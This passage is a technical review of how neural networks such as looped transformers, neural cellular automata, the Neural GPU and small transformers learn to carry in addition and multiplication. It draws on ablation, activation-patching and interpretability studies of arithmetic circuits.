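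Even the routing can differ between networks that solve the same task. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied two looped transformers, which apply the same three layers repeatedly and have no copy gates. Both networks had to start from one entity in a knowledge graph and follow a chain of relations to another. MR-Loop keeps the current entity at a fixed position and fetches the relations one by one, while DR-Loop passes the entity along from relation to relation, much as the Neural Data Router does. They confirmed both accounts by activation patching. In DR-Loop, for instance, they used a chain of 14 relations, longer than the maximum of 11 in training, and replaced the state at the fifth relation with one from a different starting entity. In 73.4% of cases, the final answer changed to the one that followed from the new entity.

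They also found that a position can hold the right value in a form the network can no longer use, which a trace of where each value sits would not show. When they let DR-Loop process an entity for some extra loops, the entity was still readable from the hidden state in 96.9% of cases, but the network's score for the next entity in the chain fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a single direction to the old state raised the score to 0.698.

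On other tasks the looped transformers solved long problems correctly, although most of the intermediate values could not be found in their hidden states. One such task repeatedly multiplies a number by the next input and adds 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50. If the next input is 10, the values 5 and 10 both become 1, so the network no longer needs to know which one it had. Liang and colleagues suggest that networks use this merging. It doesn't occur in tasks where every step keeps different values apart. Addition also merges values at every generating or blocking column, so a network may write a correct digit without computing the carries in lower columns.

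## Addition by a local rule, with the carry moving as a wave

An attention head can move a value from one end of a sum to the other in a single layer. In a cellular automaton, information passes only between nearby cells, so a carry takes longer to arrive the farther it has to travel, and researchers can measure the delay.

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that update repeatedly by one shared rule, which sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its neighbours. If the cells form a row, hold 0 or 1, and read one neighbour on each side, there are eight possible neighbourhoods and therefore 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A square grid of binary cells with 3×3 neighbourhoods has 2⁵¹² possible rules. In *A New Kind of Network?*, Spitznagel and Keuper (2026) give this as a reason to learn rules from data.

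Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis*, did this with a neural cellular automaton, which replaces the rule with a small neural network f:

new state = old state + f(states of nearby cells).

Each cell's state is a vector of 16 numbers, called channels. Some channels hold the visible result, and training can use the others for anything. The weights of f are the same at every cell and every step. At each step a random half of the cells skip their update, so that the rule does not depend on a shared clock. Training runs the rule for many steps, compares the grid with a target and adjusts the weights by gradient descent through all those steps.

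### Bits as discs on a grid

In *NCPU* (Neural Cellular Processing Unit), Zhechev and Walas (2026) trained such automata to add binary numbers. Their 8-bit adder runs on a grid of 80 × 112 cells. Each bit is a disc with a radius of four cells, and every cell in the disc holds +1 for a 1 or −1 for a 0. The two numbers stand in adjacent columns on the left, and the nine bits of the answer appear on the right, with the lowest bit at the bottom. A cell reads a 7×7 neighbourhood, so information moves at most three cells per step in any direction and has to cross the cells in between to reach the output.

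Zhechev and Walas supervised only one channel inside the output discs. The loss compares this channel with the correct answer at every step of a run, which lasts between 64 and 128 steps. This rewards early answers, but because the target never changes during a run, the loss does not require the low bits to settle first. The other channels and the cells between the discs have no targets, and no target specifies the carry from one column to the next.

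With the two numbers in adjacent columns, all ten training runs of the 8-bit adder succeeded. With one number above the other in a single column, none of ten runs succeeded within 20,000 training steps. Zhechev and Walas suggest that adjacent columns help because they put the two bits of each place value side by side.

### Exact within the training horizon

Zhechev and Walas retrained several models and tested them on every possible pair of numbers to see whether the adders were exact, reading the answers at step 128. Eleven of thirteen 4-bit models were right on all 256 pairs, and the other two got one pair wrong each. Two 8-bit models got 7 and 6 of 65,536 pairs wrong. The 8-bit tests included the longest possible carry chains, which random tests mostly leave out.

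The answers did not last when the researchers ran four models for 1,024 steps. Three had lost most of their answers by step 256, and the fourth kept about half to the end. Mordvintsev and colleagues had seen the same problem in automata that grow pictures from a single cell, where some pictures died out and others never stopped growing once the automaton ran past its training length. They fixed this by starting later runs from the final grids of earlier ones, which trained the rule to keep a finished picture as well as produce it. Zhechev and Walas name stable outputs as a next step.

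They also trained adders on short numbers and tested them on longer ones by filling in discs higher up the same grid. Models trained on three or more bits got at least 98% of output bits right at every width up to eight, while models trained on two bits got worse as the numbers got longer. The researchers suggest this is because three bits is the smallest width with a middle column, where a carry can both arrive and leave.

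This is weaker evidence than the exhaustive tests. The sum of two 8-bit numbers has nine output bits, so a bit accuracy of 98% could leave up to 18% of answers wrong. The test inputs were also random, and only one random 8-bit pair in 512 sends a carry through all eight columns.

### Timing the carry

Zhechev and Walas inferred how the adders handle carries from how long each output bit took to settle. They recorded the step after which each bit stayed correct, and grouped the bits by the length of the carry chain that ended there. Bits that received no carry settled after 6 to 9 steps, while bits at the end of an eight-bit chain took 33 to 35. Settling time grew linearly with chain length, by 2.6 and 3.5 steps per extra bit in the two 8-bit models and 4.4 in a 4-bit model, or about 3.5 on average.

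For example, 127 + 1 in binary is 01111111 + 00000001. The lowest column generates a carry, the next six pass it on, and the top column blocks it. The settling steps in the table are estimates, calculated as step 7 plus the average delay for each bit of the chain.

| Column, from the right | Bits | Digit without a carry | Correct digit | Chain length | Estimated settling step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
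| 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 3 to 7 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 to 6 | 14 to 28 |
| 8 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 32 |

Zhechev and Walas saw a front in the hidden channels of a trained 8-bit model that started near the lowest output bit and moved up the grid over about 30 steps. The higher bits stayed roughly neutral until the front arrived, so the model behaved like a serial adder.

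On hardware with long wires, a parallel scan would need only one more round for a carry chain of eight than for a chain of four, because its blocks double in size every round. In the trained adders, going from a chain of four to a chain of eight added about 14 steps, as much as going from no carry to a chain of four.

However, no rule could have produced the flatter curve on this grid, because signals take time to cross it. *Fast Arithmetic in Algorithmic Self-Assembly* (Keenan, Schweller and colleagues, 2013) proves a similar limit for adders built from tiles that attach to their neighbours. If two inputs differ in one place, then after a given number of steps the results can differ only within that many tiles of that place. Adding n bits on a flat surface therefore takes time at least proportional to √n in the worst case. The paper's fastest design folds the number into short rows, computes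 each row's sum both with and without an incoming carry, and then selects the right one.

Zhechev and Walas arrange the output bits in one column, so the distance a carry travels is proportional to the length of its chain. If neighbouring discs do not overlap, their centres are at least about eight cells apart, and a signal moving three cells per step needs roughly 2.7 steps to cross that gap. The faster 8-bit model is about at this limit. Even a scan would take longer on longer chains in this layout, so linear growth in the number of steps cannot by itself rule out a scan.

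The shape of the delay curve is better evidence. A scan that ran its rounds in lockstep would settle all bits with carry chains of length five to eight in its third round, so the delay would rise in steps. The measured delay instead grew steadily with each extra bit. Together with the moving front, this makes a serial carry the better explanation.

### Removing one channel

To test whether the adders need the front or only produce it as a by-product of the addition, Zhechev and Walas set one hidden channel at a time to zero at every step. Most channels were necessary for every sum, but in each model one channel mattered mainly for carries.

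| Model | Channel removed | Sums without a carry still correct | Sums with a chain of three or more still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 8-bit model | 5 | 90% | 18% |
| Second 8-bit model | 11 | 90% | 0% |
| 4-bit model | 5 | 88% | 0% |

Only ten of the 8-bit test inputs had no carry, so 90% means nine correct sums out of ten, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 56% and almost 100%. So few inputs qualified because a random 8-bit pair produces no carries only (3/4)⁸, or 10%, of the time. There are 6,561 such pairs, so a larger test would be easy to run. Even with ten inputs, the gap between the two columns of results is too wide to be due to chance.

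The ablation doesn't show whether the channel transmits the carry or only keeps the grid stable until the carry reaches the higher bits. Sums with long carry chains also take longest to settle, so either role could produce the same pattern. Activation patching could distinguish the two by copying the channel's values from a sum that has a carry into one that has none.

### Long carries in the Neural GPU

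Eight bits is a short test of carrying, as an earlier local network shows. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced the Neural GPU, which writes the whole input into a grid and applies the same small gated convolutions for as many steps as the input has symbols. A convolution computes each cell's new values from its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere, and Kaiser and Sutskever compared the network to a cellular automaton. The input listed the two numbers one after the other, so the network had to bring matching digits together as well as carry.

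After training on numbers of up to 20 bits, the best model made no errors on sums of 2,000 bits. Only a few of the 729 models in a typical search generalised that far.

*Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) then tested such networks on sums with long carry chains. Models that solved more than 99% of long random sums typically failed once a carry had to travel more than about 20 bits. A random binary sum carries a given bit k places with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so such cases were rare in both the training examples and the random tests. Adding hard examples to the training data, where the numbers had 20 digits, produced models that usually handled carry chains of length 20 but not 30.

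In decimal, long carry chains are rarer still. Price and colleagues trained 1,121 decimal adders that differed only in their random seed, and measured the chain length at which each began to fail more than half the time. For 94% of them, that length was between seven and nine digits. Almost all the rest reached at least 33, and the best reached 112. From this distribution they estimated that finding a model that could carry across 1,000 digits would take about 200 million attempts.

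The Neural GPU applied one local rule everywhere and ran for enough steps for a carry to cross the whole number, but these properties do not guarantee that training finds a rule that can carry over any distance.

### Rules that settle and stay settled

Wei (2026) argues in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* that a third property is necessary: small errors must disappear instead of building up. Wei's automaton therefore rounds every cell to one of a few discrete symbols after each step. It stops when a step changes nothing, so a finished answer stays as it is.

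Wei trained the 99-parameter adder on 16-bit numbers and tested it on numbers of up to a million bits. It got every sum right, including the worst case, a row of 1s plus 1.

| Length in bits | Steps, random sums | Steps, 1…1 + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 | 17 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,025 |
| 1,000,000 | 22 | 1,000,001 |

In the worst case, addition takes one step per bit, plus one more. Random sums take far fewer steps because their carry chains are short. In a million random columns, the longest run of columns that pass a carry is about 20, since half of all columns pass a carry and log₂ of a million is about 20. Keenan and colleagues use the same fact to build a tile adder that takes logarithmic time on average, although carries still move through each chain one column at a time. Logarithmic timing on random sums is therefore not evidence of a parallel scan, and distinguishing a scan from a carry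 wave requires sums with long carry chains.

Wei also trained the network differently from Zhechev and Walas, starting the automaton from random states and using the known rule to supply the correct next state of every cell. The serial carry was therefore part of the training data, and the timing only shows that the network learned it. In the adders of Zhechev and Walas, the carry wave emerged without such targets.

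A network that predicts each step correctly may still fail on longer numbers. In a follow-up on multiplication, *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) trained five other networks, including transformers, on single steps. All five predicted single steps perfectly but failed when they ran the steps repeatedly on numbers longer than those in training.

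Discrete states also make a proof possible. A cell that reads a fixed number of neighbours, each with finitely many possible symbols, has only finitely many possible inputs. Checking the learned rule on all of them would prove that it matches the intended rule at any length, much as checking every column total did for the network of Lan and colleagues.

### A proof that training can find the steps

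Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) prove in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* that gradient descent can teach two-layer networks the steps of binary addition exactly, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Working on all columns at once, their adder replaces the two bits in each column with their sum digit and a carry, then moves each carry into the next column as a new bit to add. Repeating this at most 2n times adds two n-bit numbers, and a carry again moves up one column at a time.

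Each training example is an instruction for a single column. Each column needs four examples, three for the bit pairs that contain at least one 1 and one for moving a carry. Adding two 10-bit numbers therefore requires only 40 examples, although there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible pairs.

An actual sum activates several instructions at once, and the proof has to show that they do not interfere. Back de Luca and colleagues encode the examples as perpendicular vectors, so that the output, averaged over networks, is a weighted sum of the training answers. Matching instructions get a positive weight, and the rest get zero or a small negative weight. An output bit that should be 1 comes out positive as long as fewer than four non-matching instructions also set that bit, and when adding numbers at most one does. Individual networks vary around this average, so the method averages many of them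 and rounds the result after each step. The number of networks needed grows roughly with the square of the number of bits.

The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and training data that spells out every instruction. Back de Luca and colleagues checked the predicted averages for addition numerically, but trained networks, with 50,000 hidden units, only on the simpler task of rearranging bits. The network's input size also depends on the length of the numbers, so adding longer numbers requires retraining.

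## Small transformers that add long numbers from left to right

A local rule can run for as many steps as it takes to propagate a carry, but an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. When it writes a sum in the usual order, it must also start with the most significant digit, which can depend on digits in the last column.

In 555 + 448 = 1003, the units column generates a carry, and the tens and hundreds columns, which both add up to 9, pass it along. The transformer has to work out this carry before it writes the leading 1. Unlike the one-way finite-state machines that fail at this task, it can look back at the whole question through attention. It can also start computing before it writes the answer, because each token of the question gives it another position for computation.

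### A one-layer adder with a narrow window

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads to add two five-digit numbers. They trained it on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, too few for it to memorise the answers. During training, the error followed a different curve for each answer digit, and they concluded that the model runs a separate stream of computation for each digit.

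After the equals sign, the heads move through the columns from left to right, one column per step. They are staggered, so three neighbouring columns are in view at once. To produce the thousands digit, the heads supply three pieces of information:

- the last digit of the sum in the thousands column (ten possible values)
- whether the hundreds column generates, passes or blocks a carry (three values)
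- whether the tens column generates a carry (two values)

The feed-forward layer then needs a lookup table with only 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 entries. Quirke and Barez inferred this table from the layer's size but did not test for it.

Ablation supports other parts of the account. Overwriting everything the model had computed before the equals sign did not hurt its performance, so all the useful computation happens in the last few positions. On questions without carries, replacing the output of the head that adds the current column with its average raised the loss, the error measure that training minimises, from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08, but these questions don't test what those heads do with carries.

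The clear match between heads and tasks results partly from the model's design. Quirke and Barez chose three heads because that number gave the clearest separation. With two heads, each head handled several tasks, and with four, two heads had the same attention pattern.

A window of three columns is too narrow for long carry chains. The model can add 45 + 55 but is unreliable on 445 + 555. For 555 + 448, the rule above gives 0003. It writes 0 for the thousands digit because the hundreds column would pass on a carry but the tens column does not generate one.

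This rule fails exactly when two neighbouring columns pass and a carry arrives from below them. This happens in 1.35% of random five-digit sums (3 possible places × 0.45 for a generating column × 0.1 for each of the two passing columns). In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a similar one-layer model that made 12,621 errors on a million questions, or 1.26%, which is close to the predicted rate if the questions were random. A rule that looked only one column down would fail on about 17% of random sums.

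More training examples with long carry chains made this model learn faster but did not reduce its final loss. Four or five heads did not help either. The smallest design that clearly did better had two layers with three heads each.

### Deciding on the carry and adding it

A second layer can use what the first has computed about each column. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, traced how two-layer models divide the work of adding three-digit numbers whose total is below 1,000. The main models are encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, and they predict all three answer digits at once.

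In the first layer, attention brings together the two digits of each column. The hidden states then form groups according to whether the column's sum reaches 10, with a sum of 9 as a special case. In the second layer, attention brings in information from the next lower column, and the hidden states regroup according to whether a carry arrives. The last feed-forward layer adds the carried 1.

Kruthoff checked this by setting components to zero. One attention head in the second layer always mattered more than the other, and Kruthoff calls it the decision head. The table gives averages over six training runs. "Off by 1" means the answer digit was 1 too high when no carry arrived, or 1 too low when one did.

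| Answer digit | Carry arriving | No decision head: correct | No decision head: off by 1 | No final feed-forward layer: correct | No final feed-forward layer: off by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | none | 52% | 48% | 90% | 10% |
| Hundreds | generated in the tens | 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Hundreds | generated in the units, passed by the tens | 100% | 0% | 12% | 88% |
| Tens | none | 31% | 69% | 95% | 5% |
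| Tens | generated in the units | 100% | 0% | 10% | 90% |

Without the final feed-forward layer, the model adds the columns correctly but usually omits the carry. Removing the decision head instead makes it often add unneeded carries, though it never omits a needed one. The rate of unneeded carries varied widely between runs, so the averages of 52% and 31% may not describe any single model well. Kruthoff also found that, in one model, removing about 86 of the final layer's 128 neurons eliminated carrying without affecting any other sums.

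Small models that write the answer one digit at a time showed the same division of labour, but not in every case. In one run with less training data, the first layer had already fetched the information from the column below. In three-layer models, the decision seemed to be spread over the second and third layers.

Kruthoff's three-digit sums leave out the hardest case, a carry that passes through more than one column. Their totals stay below 1,000, so a carry can pass through only the tens column. A four-digit model of the same design also reached perfect accuracy on sums where a carry can pass through two columns, the length at which the one-layer rule begins to fail. Neither experiment shows how a model handles a carry that crosses ten columns.

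### Labels for undecided columns

The current version of *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, from 2026, addresses this question. Quirke and colleagues trained transformers with two or three layers on numbers of 5 to 15 digits and derived an algorithm from what they found inside. Column 0 is the units column, and Dₙ and D′ₙ are the two digits in column n. For each column the algorithm computes a digit sum and a carry label:

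SAₙ = (Dₙ + D′ₙ) mod 10

STₙ = 1 if Dₙ + D′ₙ ≥ 10; 0 if Dₙ + D′ₙ ≤ 8; U if Dₙ + D′ₙ = 9.

U stands for "uncertain". Nothing can carry into the units column, so a sum of 9 there gets the label 0. A rule called TriAdd combines a label X with a label Y from lower columns:

TriAdd(X, Y) = Y if X is U, and X otherwise.

Applying TriAdd all the way down to the units column gives the resolved carry, SVₙ, which is always 0 or 1. For example, SV₂ = TriAdd(TriAdd(ST₂, ST₁), ST₀). Each answer digit is then (SAₙ + SVₙ₋₁) mod 10, and the leading digit is the resolved carry out of the top column. For 555 + 448 this gives:

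| Column | Digits | SA | ST | Resolved carry out | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | – | – | – | – | 1, the carry from the hundreds |
| Hundreds | 5, 4 | 9 | U | TriAdd(TriAdd(U, U), 1) = 1 | (9 + 1) mod 10 = 0 |
| Tens | 5, 4 | 9 | U | TriAdd(U, 1) = 1 | (9 + 1) mod 10 = 0 |
| Units | 5, 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The labels 1, 0 and U correspond to generating, blocking and passing columns. TriAdd is the rule that Brent and Kung used to combine neighbouring blocks in their parallel adder. Quirke and colleagues call their algorithm novel, but its combining rule dates from 1982 or earlier.

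Because this rule is associative, a model can apply it from left to right. It can store U when it reads the hundreds digit of 448, keep U after the tens digit, and change it to 1 when it reads the 8. This running value determines only the leading digit of the sum. The hundreds digit depends on the carry out of the tens column, the tens digit on the carry out of the units column, and so on, so a sum of n digits requires n resolved carries.

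Subtraction works the same way with borrows. A column's label is 1 if the upper digit is smaller than the lower one, 0 if it is larger, and U if they are equal. The resolved borrow from the top column also determines the sign. In 325 − 329, the hundreds and tens columns are labelled U and the units column borrows, so the answer is negative. The model must then subtract 325 from 329 and write the result as −004. Models trained on both operations mostly reuse their addition components. In one that started from a copy of a trained addition model, 88% of the copied components still in use served addition, and 83% served subtractions with a positive answer.

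### Testing the algorithm on 46 models

Quirke and colleagues trained 16 models on addition only, 7 on subtraction only and 23 on both. To teach long carries, they altered 60% of the training questions to make rare cases more common, for instance by changing some digits so that their columns added up to 9. Twenty-nine models (13 trained on addition, 2 on subtraction and 14 on both) made fewer than ten errors per million questions on each operation they had learned.

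This standard is not very strict for long carries. A carry passes through six or more columns in about two of every million random ten-digit sums, so a model that got all of those sums wrong could still meet the standard. The enriched training data makes such a failure less likely, and Quirke and colleagues report that their models solve sums such as 5555555555 + 4444444448.

Quirke and colleagues then searched each model for nodes that could carry out each subtask. A node is one attention head or feed-forward layer at one token position. A candidate for a carry label had to read the two digits of the relevant column and come before any step that uses the label, and its outputs had to fall into the expected three clusters. Ablating it also had to produce the predicted errors. In all 27 accurate addition and mixed models, they found a node for every required subtask, in an order that works.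 They call this shared structure the circuit skeleton.

The researchers used activation patching on four models that add numbers of six or eight digits to test whether they resolve long carries, which the search does not show. For example, 555 + 443 and 555 + 448 differ in whether a carry reaches the hundreds column. If a signal inside the model represents that carry, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the hundreds digit of the answer from 9 to 0. As a control, copying it from 555 + 442 should change nothing, because no carry reaches the hundreds column there either. Swapping just the deciding carry changed only the affected answer digit, and the control swaps left it unchanged.

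Quirke and colleagues also gradually moved the carry signal from one value to the other. The answer digit changed abruptly at a threshold, so the last stage works as a step function. They found this in addition models of five sizes, from 5 to 13 digits, and in the mixed models. Several heads delivered the same carry, and no single node was necessary.

The researchers tested whether the nodes on the map were enough to perform the addition. In a five-digit model, they kept 48 of the 152 nodes and replaced each remaining node's output with that node's average. The model retained 94% of its original accuracy. When they instead replaced those outputs with outputs from unrelated questions, it retained 62%. When they kept random sets of 48 nodes, the model retained none of its accuracy under either method.

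The random sets are a weak control because most of them will lack at least one head that reads an essential digit, which is enough to make the answer wrong. The comparison therefore shows that the map includes the important nodes, but not that each node does the task the map assigns to it. The drop to 0.62 also suggests that the discarded nodes can still affect the answer when their outputs are misleading.

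The same test showed that the maps of the mixed models were incomplete. With only the mapped nodes, the six-digit model kept about half of its accuracy on subtractions with a positive answer and 0.37 on those with a negative one. The missing nodes were heads that deliver the borrow. Each was redundant, so ablating them one at a time had shown no effect. Restoring about ten of them raised subtraction accuracy to at least 0.94, whereas adding ten random nodes hardly helped.

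### What the accurate models share

The accurate models agree on what they compute much more than on where and when they compute it.

| Aspect | Shared | Varies |
|---|---|---|
| Subtasks | nodes for the digit sums, carry labels and resolved carries, in a workable order | whether the model also computes a redundant yes-or-no carry for each column |
| Division among heads | several heads deliver each resolved carry | which head does which subtask, and how many duplicates there are |
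| Carry labels | outputs form three clusters | the shape and position of the clusters |
| Timing | the model computes each column's own carry early | the resolved carry appears two tokens late with five or six digits and three tokens late with eight |
| Final stage | a step function adds the carry | in mixed models, the route by which the carry or borrow arrives |

The evidence for the entry on subtasks comes from the search in all 27 models, but the evidence for the other shared properties comes mainly from the few models that Quirke and colleagues studied closely. They say that their maps become less complete as the models get larger, and that they ran the sufficiency tests on one training run per type of model. They did not establish that any single head selects the column that decides the carry. For numbers with ten or more digits, their probes could not reliably locate the source of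 the running carry. They do not claim that large language models add in the same way.

### Whether a shared skeleton means a shared algorithm

Any adder that works on digits needs each column's last digit and the incoming carry, so finding nodes for those in the skeleton is unsurprising. Finding the carry labels is more informative, because exact addition from left to right is possible without them.

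*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a transformer with hand-set weights that holds the whole sum as one number in a single activation, without classifying any column. Its attention does this by weighting each digit by a power of ten. For 555 + 448, the activation is 1003, so the model writes 1, the largest digit that fits in the thousands place, which leaves 3, and then writes 0, 0 and 3. The model needs 64-bit arithmetic because ordinary 32-bit numbers hold only about seven decimal digits, and its author doubts that training could find these weights. On a leaderboard of tiny adders kept by Papailiopoulos, a 36-parameter model of this kind gets all 10,000 random test sums right, as do other hand-set models that detect carries explicitly.

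Some of the evidence from Quirke and colleagues fits both designs. A model could hold the total of the lower columns as a number and check whether it exceeds 99, and this step function would also pass the patching controls. The three clusters are better evidence for labels. However, the patching experiments treat each column's own carry as a binary signal, which cannot distinguish passing columns from blocking ones. The evidence for the third label therefore comes mainly from the plots. In models with 10 to 13 digits, the signals for "carry" and "no carry" were also closer together. Quirke and colleagues say that this is consistent with a place-value code, in which digits in higher columns count for more, as in the hand-set adder. Trained models may therefore combine features of both designs.

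The order of the steps is also uncertain. The published formula combines the highest labels first, but the steps that Quirke and colleagues list for their five-digit model start with the units and tens. Both orders give the same resolved carry, so testing that carry cannot show which one a model uses. The algorithm also resolves every carry by the equals sign, whereas the probes found resolved carries only later. The 27 models plausibly compute the same intermediate quantities, but the evidence does not establish whether they combine them in the same order, which is the main difference between a serial adder and a scan.

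Sun and Toneva (2026) treat this as a general problem in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They note that fitting a proposed algorithm is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network runs it, and that one circuit can match several algorithms. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they alter the parts of each network that do not affect its behaviour, and check whether the altered copies resemble their own original more than the other network.

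They tested the method on transformers that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six hand-written methods sort the list, and the other two count. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, but the similarity score averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The score can measure partial similarity between methods, which a yes-or-no search for a skeleton cannot detect. Quirke and colleagues report no such comparison between their models.

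Other experiments confirm that equally accurate networks can have different circuits. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 gated recurrent networks on parity, all with perfect accuracy. In each network, they looked for the smallest set of hidden units that encodes the parity, so that swapping those units changes the answer as it should more than 90% of the time. The set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They also found that language models that differed only in their random seed needed either two or three attention heads for one grammatical task. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two transformers that add two-digit numbers correctly. One has scattered attention, while the other, trained to use few attention connections, attends to the carry only when a sum needs it.

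These results fit the variation that Quirke and colleagues found in the roles of individual heads. The skeleton is worth reporting because 27 models could have produced the same answers without computing any of the same intermediate quantities.

### Which digits transformers learn first

The order in which a model learns the digits could also be a clue to its method. The schoolbook procedure suggests that a model would learn the units first, because they need no carry. *Shattered Compositionality* found the opposite order for sums of two numbers as well as four. It found the same order in a transformer with 100 million parameters and in a pretrained language model with a billion.

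The proposed explanation concerns what a model can learn from one operand digit at a time. If the first number ends in 7, every last digit of the sum is still equally likely, because the second number can end in any digit. But a first number that begins with 9 makes a large leading digit more likely. The paper measures this with mutual information, the amount one quantity reveals about another. For random numbers, mutual information is above zero between an operand's highest digit and the answer's highest digit, and zero between any single operand digit and the lower answer digits.

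Once the model has the carry out of a lower column, it can partly predict that column's answer digit. For example, if one of the two digits in the units column is 9 and the column sends out no carry, the other digit must be 0 and the answer digit must be 9. According to this account, learning the high digits gives the model information about carries, which then makes the lower digits learnable.

To test it, the researchers replaced the thousands digit of each training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. The error on the lower digits stayed near 90%, the chance level, even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. The same happened when they left the answers correct but gave the model no feedback on the thousands digit, so the random digits did not cause the failure. Randomising the units digit did not stop the model from learning the others.

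The dependence is weaker in some formats. When the model wrote the highest digit first, randomising the hundreds digit made it learn the tens and units about five times more slowly but did not stop it from learning them. In an encoder-based variant, the error on the units digit eventually fell below the error on the tens digit. With two other ways of representing positions, the model learned the higher digits in the usual order but had not learned the units after two million steps.

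*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) offers similar evidence from transformers that add numbers of up to four digits and write the answer from the lowest digit up. They learn the top digit, which is the final carry, before the loss suddenly drops as they learn the rest. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports a different order for four-digit multiplication, in which models learn the outer digits of the answer first and the middle ones last.

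A one-layer model can also learn the units digit first, as in schoolbook addition. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, trained one on sums of two five-digit numbers, and the units digit converged much faster than the others. The model's error on carries that cross several columns stayed noisy. The one-layer model of Quirke and Barez falls in between. It learned the leading digit, which is always 0 or 1, much faster than the rest, but the error on the units digit became very low soon after it began to fall.

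Part of the disagreement may come from what "first" means. A leading digit is easy to guess roughly but hard to get exactly right, because any lower column can affect it. The units digit is hard to guess from partial information but easy to get right once the model combines the two digits. This does not explain why Qiu and colleagues reported that the units converged first with two operands and *Shattered Compositionality* reported that they converged last. The models differed in depth, training data and several other settings, and the results do not show which of these matters.

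Because they learned the highest digits first, the half-trained models in *Shattered Compositionality* gave answers numerically close to the true sum even while they got many lower digits wrong, and the typical error shrank as training continued. Such a model can estimate the size of the sum before it can compute the digits exactly, which looks more like the running number of the hand-set adder than like a set of column labels. But the paper examined only the models' outputs and did not look for either mechanism inside them.

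A circuit may reflect the order in which the model learned its parts. In the five-digit model that Quirke and colleagues analysed, the hundreds digit of the answer depends on the carry out of the tens column. The model works out that carry while reading the question, but at the hundreds digit it calculates the tens column again from its two digits. It uses the earlier result only when the two results disagree. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the model learned the local calculation from the two digits early, when it was about 90% accurate, and later learned to use the earlier result for the rare cases that remained.

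## Multiplication, where carries are larger than one

A yes-or-no signal is enough to store a carry in addition, but multiplying a long number by a single digit produces carries of up to 8. A one-way transducer with nine states can compute this. When both factors are long, each column sums several products, and the carries grow with the length of the factors.

### Column sums and carries

Number the digits of the two factors from the units up, as a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, and b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on. The product aᵢ × bⱼ belongs to column i + j, and the column sum Sₖ adds up all the products in column k. If γₖ is the carry into column k, with γ₀ = 0, the answer digit and the next carry are

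dₖ = (Sₖ + γₖ) mod 10

γₖ₊₁ = (Sₖ + γₖ) / 10, rounded down.

Sₖ + γₖ is the column total. Its last digit goes into the answer, and the rest moves to the next column. For 9988 × 9897 = 98,851,236, this gives:

| Column | Products | Column sum | Carry in | Column total | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8·7 | 56 | 0 | 56 | 6 |
| 1 | 8·9 + 8·7 | 128 | 5 | 133 | 3 |
| 2 | 8·8 + 8·9 + 9·7 | 199 | 13 | 212 | 2 |
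| 3 | 8·9 + 8·8 + 9·9 + 9·7 | 280 | 21 | 301 | 1 |
| 4 | 8·9 + 9·8 + 9·9 | 225 | 30 | 255 | 5 |
| 5 | 9·9 + 9·8 | 153 | 25 | 178 | 8 |
| 6 | 9·9 | 81 | 17 | 98 | 8 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Column 3 uses all eight digits of the factors directly. Its four products add up to 280 and the lower columns contribute another 21, so it carries 30 to column 4. Column 4 has only three products, but the carry it receives depends on the ten products in the lower columns. The outer digits are easier because column 0 needs a single product and a rough estimate, such as 10,000 × 9,900 = 99,000,000, often gives the leading digit.

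When two n-digit numbers are multiplied, the largest possible carry is 9n − 1, which occurs when every digit is 9. This is 17 for two-digit factors and 35 for four-digit factors. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) works through the two-digit case, 99 × 99.

The shortcut of recovering each carry from the answer digit just written also fails when carries are large, because comparing that digit with its column sum gives only the last digit of the incoming carry. In column 3 above, for example, the digit 1 and the column sum 280 are consistent with carries of 1, 11 and 21.

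### Why ordinary training stalls

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with four attention heads on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, with every number written ones digit first. After 13 passes through the data, it got about 81% of the answer digits right but only 1% of whole answers, and it was no better after 60. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did equally badly.

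Both networks learned columns 0, 1 and 7 first and then stalled. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had reached a local optimum, a set of weights that small changes do not improve, and that the middle digits never received the gradients needed to connect them to the distant digits they depend on. The recurrence suggests that this happened because leaving out even one of a middle column's products makes the last digit of the total close to random, so combining only some of the products barely reduces the error.

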